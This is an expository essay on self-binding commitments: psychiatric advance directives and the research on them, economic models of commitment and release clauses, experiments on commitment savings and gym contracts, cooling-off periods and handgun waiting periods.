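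Gergel and Owen reply that a person's legal capacity, his standing as a holder of rights, is separate from his ability to make a particular decision at a given time. Illness or drunkenness can take away that ability without affecting his legal capacity. P would keep all his rights during an episode, including the right to have a tribunal review his detention. They also think that respecting P as a rights-holder includes respecting his view that he loses control when he is manic, and his request for help when that happens. Dutch patients' organizations asked for a self-binding law themselves, which supports Gergel and Owen's argument.

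A critic could object that P's choice is less free than it looks, because the present system will probably commit him eventually and he may be asking for early compulsion only because he dreads late compulsion. But P has considered treatment at home and says it doesn't suit him when he is becoming unwell. Patients who feel differently can use a directive to ask for more support at home as soon as the signs appear, with hospital as the last resort.

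The objection can also be about equal treatment. Gloeckler and colleagues note that Dutch law requires proof of capacity for psychiatric directives but not for any other kind. This requirement looks discriminatory if the directive only refuses treatment. It is easier to defend if the directive lets doctors use force, since anyone asking for that, with or without a mental illness, should probably have to show that she understands it. Germany has gone furthest towards treating everyone alike, but its law would not allow the directive P wants.

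## What studies of psychiatric directives have found

P wants a self-binding directive, and Dutch patients' organizations asked for a law allowing them. Researchers know a fair amount about how many other patients want one, but much less about whether a directive helps them.

### What patients want

In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed its mailing list an online survey about planning care in advance. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 77% of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

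Of these respondents, 565 explained their answers clearly enough to analyse. The share of them who endorsed self-binding was 82%, a figure that is high mainly because undecided people seldom gave reasons. Among the endorsers, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk, so most made the argument from impaired judgment rather than the argument from harm.

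About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Forty per cent said their thinking during an episode could still be valid, and the same proportion objected that overriding them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One said they enjoyed being manic, got a lot done while manic, and expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment anyway. A few feared instead that a directive would stop doctors from choosing the best treatment.

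The survey probably overstates support among patients in general. Bipolar UK wrote to 20,134 people, and only 5.6% of them, patients and carers together, completed a questionnaire. People who care about advance planning were presumably more likely to respond. Most of those who gave reasons were white British, and two-thirds had a degree.

A bigger problem is that the question didn't mention force. Respondents were asked whether a care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. A plan can also ask for treatment at home or refuse a drug, and one opponent objected that somebody who had asked to stay at home might need to be in hospital. Some of the 77% may therefore have wanted protection from treatment. Others clearly meant what P means, including one respondent who gives staff permission to detain them and said this "gives back the power to me".

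Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, avoided this ambiguity by explaining self-binding to each participant first. They interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals in Germany, and held a discussion with five researchers. The patients tended to see early admission as help, even if involuntary, but participants were more critical of early forced medication. A directive like P's asks for both, though a patient might reasonably want only the early admission.

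All the German groups worried that a lower threshold could lead to more coercion. One professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel and announcing that it was time to use it. Participants wanted at least two psychiatrists to assess capacity. German law doesn't provide for self-binding, so they were discussing a kind of directive that none of them had used.

Scholars have been more divided than patients. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed the reasons given for and against directives in 50 academic articles. The most common reason in favour was that directives promote patients' autonomy (38 articles), and the most common reason against was that they diminish it (26). Part of the disagreement arises because some writers use "autonomy" to mean freedom in the moment and others use it to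 mean living by long-term plans. Many also don't say whether the directive would override a patient who still has capacity, although the most serious objections concern that case.

The counts measure how often scholars mention a reason, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. Only one of the 50 articles, the one on the Bipolar UK survey, mentioned losing the benefits of mania. Only seven offered any empirical evidence.

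### Directives in use

Dutch directives have legal force, so patients there can describe what happens when one is used. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert between 2020 and 2021 for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives: an interview study* (2023). One patient said that without her directive nobody could admit her in time, because she never becomes dangerous enough to meet the ordinary criteria. A psychologist described a patient who recovered more slowly the longer she went without medication. In her directive she asked for medication as soon as possible, and she received it.

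Other directives failed. One patient had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that she had a directive. Another patient's sister phoned to say that the patient was becoming ill. The staff answered that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks the sister was clearly right. A third patient's directive allows "a bit of excitement", and she admitted that it is hard to tell when this becomes the start of mania.

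None of those interviewed raised the fundamental objections common in the academic literature, such as the impossibility of changing one's mind. Van Melle and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the patients they recruited all had directives and were found through the professionals who treated them. A patient hospitalized for a week because of a false alarm might well have torn up her directive, which would have made her ineligible for the study.

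In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) followed one patient from drafting a directive, through a manic episode, to her recovery. They believe it is the first case report on the experience of using one. "Jessica", a Londoner in her fifties, had lived with bipolar disorder for decades. She was about to start a new job and feared losing it if she had another episode. Her document was not binding in English law, but it was close to what Gergel and Owen had proposed. In it, she asked to be assessed under the Mental Health Act in a crisis and described how she behaves when she has lost capacity.

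Her clinicians postponed the drafting when they noticed she was depressed. She still had capacity, but she found it hard to imagine getting better. She completed the document in August 2021, after the depression had lifted.

When Jessica began to relapse, she at first agreed with her directive. As the mania grew worse, she told the clinicians to disregard it because she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, and a clinician who checked the records would have found the postponed meeting. As with Daniel's broken car, the clinicians still had to decide whether this fact supported her request.

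Stephenson and colleagues think the document made this manageable. The clinicians had two pieces of evidence about whether she had been fit to write it: a note in which she wrote that she had been depressed and was by then thinking clearly, and a consultant psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity made at the time. To judge her present state, they had her description of how she loses capacity and a list of the changes in her speech, thoughts and behaviour that point to mania. So they could answer her argument without simply dismissing it as a symptom.

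Jessica had contact with at least 13 professionals on the way to her compulsory admission, and only two, both psychiatrists, mentioned using her directive. Both had worked in a team with psychiatrists from the research project. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* recommends digital directives to make them accessible in a crisis, but Jessica's was already in her electronic record, with an alert in capital letters telling staff to read it.

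Almost a year after her detention, Jessica said that professionals should follow the wishes she expresses when well and, if necessary, override the ones she expresses when ill. She kept the self-binding part of the document but asked that police attend an assessment only if necessary, because having so many people come into her home had frightened her. She had wanted professionals to override her when ill before the episode too, so her view can't merely be gratitude that the treatment produced.

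Still, this is only one patient, and the researchers chose her partly because her case showed self-binding clearly. Clinicians detained her under the ordinary criteria and might have done so without the document. She had also set a later trigger for admission than P had, writing that she needs to be in hospital when she is "psychotically manic". Her case is good evidence that a directive can withstand a clever objection, but it tells us little about admitting someone at the first signs of illness.

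### Trials of directives without self-binding

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that randomly assigned 394 French adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder to two groups. One group received a form for an advance directive and could write it with a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness and training in supporting others. The other group received usual care. Over the next year, 27.0% of the directive group and 39.9% of the usual-care group had at least one compulsory admission.

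The trial studied advance directives in general. Patients recorded their treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping, and the trial report describes no clause asking staff to override a later refusal. The trial also counted compulsory admission as a bad outcome, but patients use self-binding directives to request it, so P would have counted as a failure even if his directive had worked as he wanted.

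The directives seem to have worked mostly by persuasion. Nearly as many people went into hospital in the directive group (70) as in the control group (79). But 17 of the 70 had only voluntary admissions, while everyone admitted in the control group had at least one compulsory admission. Tinland and colleagues suggest that a directive makes people more willing to accept a voluntary admission in a crisis. Similarly, some of the Dutch interviewees said that a self-binding directive can remind a patient of what he wanted. Loubière, Loundou and colleagues found in *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness* (2023) that the directive group also spent fewer days in psychiatric hospital, an average of 45 compared with 57 in the control group.

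It is less clear that the documents themselves reduced compulsory admissions. At the control group's rate, about 25 more people in the directive group would have had a compulsory admission. Patients or staff used only 29 of the group's directives in a crisis, and staff complied with 22. Even if each of those 22 had prevented a compulsory admission, they wouldn't account for the whole difference. Talking to a peer worker, or thinking through the last crisis while writing the directive, may have helped more than the finished document. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect.

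An earlier and larger English trial, CRIMSON, tested the joint crisis plan, a statement of preferences for a future emergency that the patient negotiates with the clinical team. It found almost no effect (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013, *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*).

| | French trial | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 394, all with a compulsory admission in the past year | 569, all with some psychiatric admission in the past two years |
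| Who helped with the document | Peer workers | Mental health nurses |
| Completed it | 55% | 78% |
| Had a compulsory admission, document group | 27.0% in 12 months | 18% in 18 months |
| Had a compulsory admission, control group | 39.9% in 12 months | 20% in 18 months |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.92) | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.39) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that compulsory admission was less common in the group with the document. The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

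Thornicroft and colleagues point to poor implementation. Some sites did not carry out the plans fully, and staff combined the planning with routine review meetings that paid little attention to what patients wanted. An earlier, smaller English trial of similar plans had much better results. In that trial, 13% of patients with a plan were compulsorily admitted, compared with 27% of those without, according to Barrett, Waheed and colleagues (2013) in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment*. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference to clinicians' commitment, since most of the local teams in the smaller trial knew the nurse who ran the planning, while CRIMSON's teams didn't know theirs. Unfinished plans were not the problem, since 221 of the 285 people in CRIMSON's plan group completed the process, a higher proportion than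 in France, according to *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*.

Clinicians' commitment may also explain part of the difference between the results of CRIMSON and the French trial, but the comparison groups differed too. Hardly anyone in the French control group had any crisis plan. English patients in usual care were already supposed to receive a written care plan with a section on crises, so CRIMSON compared a better plan with an ordinary one. The French participants were also at higher risk, so there were more compulsory admissions to prevent. The two confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the true effects may differ less than the headline results do. Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five earlier trials, which estimated that advance statements reduce the risk of compulsory admission by 25%.

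### What nobody has tested

No trial, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have tested whether a self-binding clause improves outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the existing recommendations on self-binding directives were still untested in practice. *Exploring pathways to compulsory detention in psychiatric hospital* describes FINCH, a current British project that set out to adapt a Swiss crisis-planning programme and run a feasibility trial. Its aim is again to reduce compulsory detention.

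In the announcement from Ruhr University Bochum, Scholten predicts that admitting people at the beginning of a crisis will shorten their stays. This is plausible, and the case of the Dutch psychologist's patient is consistent with it. But early admission could also bring in people who would have recovered at home, and their extra days in hospital might offset the days saved. A trial could test this by helping all participants write a directive and randomly assigning half of them to include a self-binding clause. It would need to measure total days in hospital, money and jobs lost, and what patients think of their treatment once they are well. Recruitment would be difficult, because van Melle and colleagues found only seven patients with directives to interview in the Netherlands, which has had them since 2008.

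Nobody seems to have measured how often triggers miss real episodes or raise false alarms, either. The sister's phone call shows that staff can miss an episode, but one case doesn't give a rate. False alarms are harder to count, because if P's doctors admit him after three days of fast speech and he never becomes manic, nobody can tell whether they stopped an episode or locked up a man who was merely excited. To avoid this problem, researchers could ask patients to record their warning signs daily before any directive takes effect, then count how often the signs came before an episode and how often they passed by themselves.

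## Unforeseen circumstances and clauses that allow release

Even if a trigger never misfired, a Ulysses contract could hold a person to a decision that no longer makes sense because of something she didn't foresee. The earlier calculation for Ruth left this out. If the restaurant could lose her $100,000 and she has a 25% chance of an episode, keeping the choice is worth −$500 to her and having her brother refuse is worth 0, so binding is slightly better. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that she will need her savings for an urgent operation, and that a refusal would then do $200,000 of harm. Binding is now worth −$4,000, so she should keep the choice.

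### What a binding leaves out

Ruth can provide for the events she foresees, for example by telling her brother to pay the hospital for an operation. For any event she didn't foresee, his only instruction is to refuse. Governments have the same difficulty. Halac and Yared point out that a fiscal constitution, which limits what a government may spend or borrow, can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock.

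The harm also tends to grow faster than the change that causes it. A promise to save $500 a month is a nuisance to someone whose rent goes up by $50, but if she loses her job, keeping the promise could make her lose her home. A large unforeseen change may remove the original reasons for the binding, which a small one usually leaves in place.

Elster was more cautious about self-binding in his later work. In *Coda*, the last chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) admits that even after his case studies he has nothing like a systematic account of when constraints help. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines ambiguities in the idea of precommitment, including the traditional claim that it is a cold decision made to prevent hot ones later.

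That claim doesn't fit every case. An angry person can bind his calmer later self, as Schelling's Mr Hyde can. People can also bind themselves against temptations they don't have. Alexis de Tocqueville was amused that Americans, who cared little for the theatre, let their town authorities censor it.

### A limit when nobody else can check the need

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines how much room to leave for surprises when a person must divide a fixed sum between immediate spending and saving. She can rule out any of the possible divisions in advance. When the time to choose comes, she learns how much she needs the money right away, which nobody else can observe, but she is also tempted to spend too much.

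If θ is her need, c her spending and k her savings, the earlier self wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the satisfaction she gets from spending and savings. The later self maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, so she gives savings too little weight. The two agree about how much θ matters. The later self will overspend if the earlier self leaves every option open, but fixing the amount of spending in advance prevents it from adjusting to θ.

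Suppose Amina has 100 to divide, β is 0.7, and her need is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Let U and W be logarithms, so that each extra unit of money adds less satisfaction than the one before. The best arrangement then requires her to save at least 46 and lets her decide what to do with the rest.

| Amina's need | Spending she would choose in advance | Spending she will want at the time | Spending with the minimum |
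|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 59 | 54 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 68 | 54 |

The reason for a minimum is that a tempted person with need θ behaves exactly like an untempted person with need θ/β. When Amina's need is 1.05, she asks for as much as the greatest possible need, 1.5, would justify. When it is higher still, she asks for more than any need could justify. Letting her spend more as her need rises above 1.05 would therefore only add to her overspending. Amador and colleagues prove that the limit should be stricter than this, and should start to bind at the need θₚ for which

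θₚ / β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ]

The right-hand side is the average need among all cases at or above the limit. For Amina, θₚ is about 0.81, so the minimum restricts her in 69% of cases. If β were 0.9, the minimum would be 42 and would restrict her in only 27%.

Amador and colleagues show that when needs vary continuously up to some greatest value, the best arrangement always includes a minimum. The minimum alone is best if and only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises to θₚ, where f is the density of needs and F is the probability of a need no greater than θ. This holds if high needs are not too much rarer than slightly lower ones. Otherwise Amina could do better by also removing a band of choices in the middle, because most people who would have chosen from that band would spend less instead. In some cases, offering options that waste money also helps, because only someone with a real need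 would accept the waste.

Their result depends on nobody else being able to check Amina's need. If an outsider could verify it, she could write a contract that let her spend 60 when her need was 1.5, and she would lose nothing to temptation. They also rule out side payments between people with different needs, so Amina cannot pay to be released from the limit.

It also matters that needs have an upper limit. Amador and colleagues mention the case of a Pareto distribution, in which very great needs are rare but have no upper bound. With β at 0.7, if the chance of a need greater than x falls more slowly than about 1/x³·³, it is best to have no limit at all. If it falls faster, it is best to fix one amount for everyone. Someone who worries about unforeseen events is unlikely to know which case applies to her.

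The same mathematics applies to a government that knows how valuable public services are this year but is biased towards spending. The minimum on savings becomes a cap on spending. A cap works well within the range of needs its authors imagined, but if a war or an epidemic pushes needs beyond that range, the cap still holds spending to the same limit.

### A rule that can be overridden at a cost

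In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann published a model of monetary policy in which a rule is relaxed in extreme events, even though nobody listed those events in advance. The government in this model wants low inflation on average but is tempted to raise output by creating surprise inflation. Because the public expects this, prices rise anyway and output doesn't. The government can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. She keeps inflation low but responds too little when a shock hits output.

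In Lohmann's model, the government can override the central banker by dismissing her, at a fixed loss to itself. Suppose the loss is 10. After an ordinary shock, the government might consider her policy 4 worse than its own, so it keeps her. After an extreme shock, her preferred policy might be 25 worse, and the government would rather lose 10 and dismiss her. She can foresee this, so she changes her policy until the difference is only 10 and keeps her job. Because the threat is enough, the government never incurs the loss. It gets a flexible response in a crisis and most of the benefit of a strict banker the rest of the time.

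When no banker gives way first, the person who wants release has to pay, and it matters where the payment goes. Suppose a town has limited its own spending. In any year, the true benefit of exceeding the limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the true cost is 50. The council should exceed the limit when the benefit is above 50. But the councillors want to be re-elected, and they always overestimate the benefit by 30.

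If the councillors can release themselves freely, they exceed the limit whenever the true benefit is above 20. This is a mistake when the benefit is between 20 and 50, which happens 30% of the time with an average loss of 15, so the expected loss is 4.5. An absolute ban is wrong half the time with an average loss of 25, so its expected loss is 12.5. If the council can exceed the limit by paying 30 to the neighbouring towns, the councillors will do so only when the benefit looks greater than 80. The payment offsets their overestimate of 30, so they exceed the limit only when the true benefit is greater than 50.

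| Arrangement | Council exceeds the limit if the true benefit is above | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free release | 20 | 4.5 |
| Absolute ban | Never | 12.5 |
| Price of 30, paid to other towns | 50 | 0 |
| Price of 30, wasted | 50 | 15 |

The loss is zero only for the region as a whole, because the money one town pays goes to another. If the council had to spend the 30 on a pointless inquiry, the region would lose that money in half of all years, and the arrangement would be worse than the ban. Charging 30 for release is better than free release only if less than 30% of the money is wasted.

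It is harder for an individual to set a price for release that does her no harm, because she loses any money she pays to someone else. She could instead pay it into an account that she can't open for a year. If she is present-biased with a β of 0.7 and would otherwise spend the money at once, locking up 100 would feel like losing about 30, but she would get all of it back.

The price also has to match the temptation. If the councillors overrated the benefit by 60, a price of 30 would leave them exceeding the limit whenever the benefit was above 20. If they weren't tempted, they would exceed it only when the benefit was above 80. Either mismatch causes a loss of 4.5, the same as free release under the original temptation.

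The ban does badly here because exceeding the limit is the right decision half the time. If the true cost were 90 instead of 50, a ban would lose only 0.5, while free release would still lose 4.5. Maria's car keys are like the second case, so Tom can simply keep them.

### How well people choose their commitments

These calculations assume that people know how tempted they will be. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested how well they choose in an experiment with 913 people, nearly all women, who lived near two bank branches in the southern Philippines. Bank marketers helped them plan how to save for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and offered a randomly chosen half an account that required fixed deposits every week or two. Each client chose her own penalty for falling three deposits behind, and the bank gave the penalty to charity. The minimum penalty was 150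 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals, roughly a day's wage.

Over about four months, the group offered the account saved on average 429 pesos more than the control group, which saved only 27. But only 114 of the 423 people who received the offer accepted it, and 63 of them defaulted. For 31 of those who defaulted, the penalty took everything they had paid in.

Bad luck doesn't explain most of these defaults. If emergencies had caused them, clients would have dropped out at a fairly steady rate. Instead, 35 clients (31%) never made another deposit after opening the account, while participants reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week. John suggests that many clients underestimated their self-control problems and chose a penalty too small to overcome them. Four out of five had picked the smallest one allowed. Too small a penalty is worse than none, since the client pays it and still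 doesn't save. When the marketers later offered clients the account again, 71% of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed their plans.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found a different kind of mistake among 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member could choose either a guaranteed $80 or $80 only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Someone who trusts herself has no reason to choose the condition, because it can only lose her the money. Yet 49% chose it, and 64% chose a version that required eight visits. The 12-visit condition added about 3.5 visits on average for members who were randomly assigned to it.

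The researchers also offered members contracts that paid $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. Nobody could need both for self-control. Carrera and colleagues think that some people misjudge complicated offers or simply like to say yes. Such errors can make demand look much higher than it is. If 5% of people really want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time, 14% will sign.

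In a randomized comparison, some gym members first saw their attendance records and learned that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made them less likely to sign up for more visits. They had become more aware of their weakness, and a person who expects to miss the target has good reason to avoid a penalty for missing it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who signed lost the equivalent of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 each for targets of 8, 12 and 16 visits respectively. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going and then crowded too many visits into the end of the month.

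Uncertainty alone should make people wary of such contracts. In an example from Carrera and colleagues, the effort of a visit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If at least 20% of visits would not be worth the effort, nobody who expects to give future benefits 80% or more of their proper weight should want any penalty. In an earlier version of the article, they add that the signers' losses are not all losses to society, because whoever collects the penalties can use them. Taking this into account, they estimate a modest overall gain, though a simple payment for each visit would have done much better.

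Both experiments concern ordinary temptation and small sums, and in neither was it anyone's job to refuse a request. P has also had about twenty episodes to learn from, while John's clients were trying a new kind of account. Still, the results show that signing a contract is weak evidence that it suits the signer, which strengthens the case for giving P some way out.

### Four ways to allow release

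The most obvious way to allow release is to list exceptions in the contract. The bank in John's study let clients close their accounts without penalty after a medical emergency or death in the family, a move out of the area, or a natural disaster. Nobody used these exceptions during the six months of the study, although 45% of participants reported at least one emergency of some kind. Some clients may have forgotten the exceptions or found them too much trouble to claim. In December 2012 a tropical storm cut off the power for six days, but the local authorities didn't classify it as a natural disaster, so the exception didn't apply, and a client whose business depended on electricity would have had to keep paying in.

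Lists of exceptions work best for events that an outsider can verify. People abuse them by making their situation fit the words, as Schelling did when he counted a sandwich as an evening meal. Daniel could do the same by damaging his own car. Adding "or any other emergency" would cover the storm, but it would also let Daniel argue about what counts as an emergency. Some AI developers have written exceptions for the case where a competitor goes ahead. An exception that depends on other people's conduct can encourage whoever is bound to look for evidence that those people have misbehaved.

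Requiring a third party's consent deals better with events nobody listed. Ruth's brother could learn about her operation and pay for it even if she had never mentioned surgery. But repeated requests can wear him down, as they might Nora, and Ruth may have picked him because he is easily persuaded. He could also abuse his power by refusing until she does him a favour, or because he expects to inherit whatever she doesn't spend. Asking two people who don't depend on each other makes both kinds of abuse harder. It also makes release slower, which could be a problem if the operation is urgent and the second person is away.

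Charging a price for release works for unforeseen events and for needs that only the person herself can observe, because nobody has to judge her reason. Its main defect is that a rich person can buy her way out on a whim, while a poor one may be unable to leave in a real emergency. Someone else may also pay the price. If Ruth's brother would release the money for $5,000, the restaurant owner might gladly lend her that amount. Whoever receives the payment gains from every release, so he shouldn't also be the one expected to talk her out of leaving.

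An escape clause can cause the crisis it was meant for when a government is the one bound. If a government can abandon a fixed exchange rate by accepting political damage, investors who expect it to do so will sell the country's currency. Defending the rate then becomes so expensive that the government does better to abandon it, even though it would have kept the rate fixed if investors had trusted it. A country in this position could end up worse off than one with no way out.

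An expiry date needs neither a judge nor a payment. It limits the damage from every unforeseen event, including those that nobody notices at the time, such as a gradual change in what the person wants, but it does nothing for someone who needs release sooner. Other people who know the date also know exactly when to try again. If Ruth's arrangement ends on 1 July, the restaurant owner can come back on 2 July, when she may be in an episode. Automatic renewal would close that gap, but an arrangement that renews unless she objects can outlast any reason for it, particularly if her brother may ignore her objections. It would be safer to have her renew it each year while she is well, although she might forget, as some respondents to the Bipolar UK survey feared.

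Ruth could combine these terms so that each makes up for a weakness in another. She might tell her brother to pay medical bills directly to the hospital, so that she has no cash to divert to the restaurant. For any need she hasn't listed, he and a friend with no stake in the money would both have to agree. The arrangement would lapse after a year unless she renewed it. Putting a price on release would add little in her case, since she would probably pay it during an episode.

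## Cooling-off periods and mandatory delays

Ruth's brother could also agree to hand over her savings seven days after she asks, whatever her reason. He would not have to judge whether she was ill, and she could still use the money for things she hadn't foreseen, as long as they could wait a week. Unlike a prohibition, a delay leaves the option open, but it relies on the impairment passing before the opportunity does. If the restaurant needs an answer by Friday, a seven-day delay has the same effect as a refusal.

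Most cooling-off periods are paternalism rather than Ulysses contracts, because legislators impose them on people who never asked for one. They still provide useful evidence about how delays affect decisions.

### How long to wait

Suppose a woman wants to resign from her job after a quarrel. There is a 0.6 chance that her judgment is impaired, and that chance halves every two days. Resigning while impaired would cost her 100, and resigning with sound judgment would do no harm. Each day of waiting costs her 2 in either case. If she resigns after t days, her expected cost is

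60 × 2^(−t/2) + 2t

Resigning at once has an expected loss of 60. Each day of waiting adds a loss of 2. The first day reduces the expected harm by nearly 18, but the eighth reduces it by only about 1.6. A wait of about 6.8 days gives the lowest expected loss, about 19. Roughly 6 of this comes from the chance that she is still impaired, and the rest comes from the delay.

| Time for the chance of impairment to halve | Best wait | Expected cost |
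|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.4 days | 12 |
| 2 days | 6.8 days | 19 |
| 5 days | 10.3 days | 35 |
| 10 days | 10.6 days | 50 |
| 20 days | 1.1 days | 60 |
| It never halves | None | 60 |

The slower the recovery, the longer the wait should be, but past a certain point waiting is hardly worthwhile. If the chance of impairment takes more than about 21 days to halve, even one day's delay does more harm than good. Delay therefore can't protect someone from a pressure that persists. A week's wait would do little for P, whose mania can last much longer, or for someone whose boss starts a new quarrel every morning.

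### Waiting first or undoing later

Some cooling-off periods make people wait before they act, and others let them act at once and reverse the decision later. A right to reverse a decision is almost no burden to someone who is sure of it, but it is useless for irreversible acts. A waiting period can also give other people time to investigate, as when police check a gun buyer's record or a government tests an AI model before its release.

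A right to undo a decision also requires the person to act. Suppose the woman could resign at once and withdraw the resignation without penalty within 6.8 days. Her expected loss would be about 6 if she were certain to withdraw it on recovering and 60 if she were certain not to, compared with 19 for the wait. The right to undo is better than the wait only if she is at least 75% likely to use it once she recovers.

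Buyers seem to use such rights much less than that. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, whose customers have three days to cancel. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of this right, 35% said nobody ever cancelled, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 10.7% of the firms he called took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. But in an official 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, several hundred had recently bought something covered by a similar rule, and none had used it to cancel.

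Most of those buyers may have been content, since only 28 reported any dissatisfaction. But 87% of the 28 did nothing about it, and some said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. The three days were also too short for many buyers to learn much, because about four in five received the goods only after the period had ended. A right to cancel might still make sellers behave better, but Sovern doubts that it does when so few people use it.

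Telling buyers about their right to cancel seems to make them more likely to use it. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) describes an Australian company that used rousing seminars to sell courses on building wealth. The one time it promoted a right to cancel, about 70% of buyers asked for their money back, after which it stopped promoting the right.

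Sellers can also use the cooling-off right to their advantage. Some dating introduction agencies in Victoria helped persuade hesitant clients to sign by telling them they would have three days to reconsider. When clients tried to cancel, the agencies phoned them, and one agent reported that only one in three still cancelled. Some used-car dealers obtained waivers of the cooling-off period in 30 to 40% of sales, usually by producing the form when buyers arrived to collect the car and were most eager to have it.

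People withdraw more readily before they sign a contract, when they can get out by doing nothing. Victorian builders said that 20 to 25% of customers might pull out during the 12 to 15 weeks it took to prepare a contract, but hardly any cancelled after signing. Retirement villages had to give people 21 days with the documents before signing and three days to cancel afterwards, and no operator interviewed could recall anyone using the three days. These customers also learned more about prices and plans as they waited, so the delay may not explain all the withdrawals.

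A law could give buyers the same advantage after a sale. Sovern mentions a model statute that the National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970. Under it, someone who bought at home from a seller would owe nothing until she confirmed the purchase in writing.

### Handgun waiting periods

Several American states make people wait between buying a handgun and receiving it. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared changes in gun deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted such waits, typically of two to seven days, with changes elsewhere. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7 to 11%. The suicide result did not hold up when they accounted for separate long-term trends in each state.

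Luca and colleagues also used a natural experiment. In 1994 the federal Brady Act forced 19 states to adopt a five-day wait so that police could check buyers' backgrounds. Gun homicides in these states again fell by 17% relative to other states, and gun suicides fell by 6%. This evidence is better in one respect, because these states hadn't chosen when to adopt the wait. But the Act introduced background checks at the same time, and the researchers could separate the two effects only by statistical adjustment.

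Later work casts doubt on the 17% fall in gun homicides. A 2024 analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by only 1%, with a 95% interval from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence as moderate for total homicides and firearm suicides, but *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* calls the evidence on firearm homicides limited.

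The evidence on suicide is more consistent, although the 2024 analysis found a fall of only 2% and could not rule out that there was no effect. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarizes a 2025 article by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waits reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, as expected if the delay itself matters, because people who live near such a state can avoid the wait by driving there.

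Wisconsin abolished its 48-hour wait for handgun purchases in June 2015. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimates that the repeal raised handgun suicides by about 30% over the next four years. But this is one state, its handgun suicide rate was already rising faster than in the states that kept their waits, and the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019. They found that firearm suicides fell by 12% after states adopted waiting periods and rose by 4.5% after states repealed them, and that longer waits had larger effects. However, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% after repeal, which a change in gun purchases can't easily explain, so something else was probably happening in those states. Hadah and colleagues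 acknowledge that states may have changed other policies at the same time, and that earlier estimates of the fall after adoption ranged from 2% to 7%. A fall in that range seems more likely than one of 12%.

### Delay as light-handed paternalism

In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues defend asymmetric paternalism, their term for rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little harm to everyone else. Cooling-off periods look like a good example. In an earlier passage quoted by Consumer Affairs Victoria, Camerer described the harm to people who don't act impulsively as merely "an unnecessary three-day wait". Someone who opposes bans could accept a delay on these grounds, because the person delayed still makes the final choice.

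Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, replies that waiting periods are not asymmetric, because they delay everyone, even people who have already thought carefully. A right to undo comes closer to being asymmetric, since a contented buyer can ignore it, though it can impose costs on the seller. Estate agents in Victoria complained that experienced buyers signed contracts for several properties at once and used the three-day cooling-off period to choose between them.

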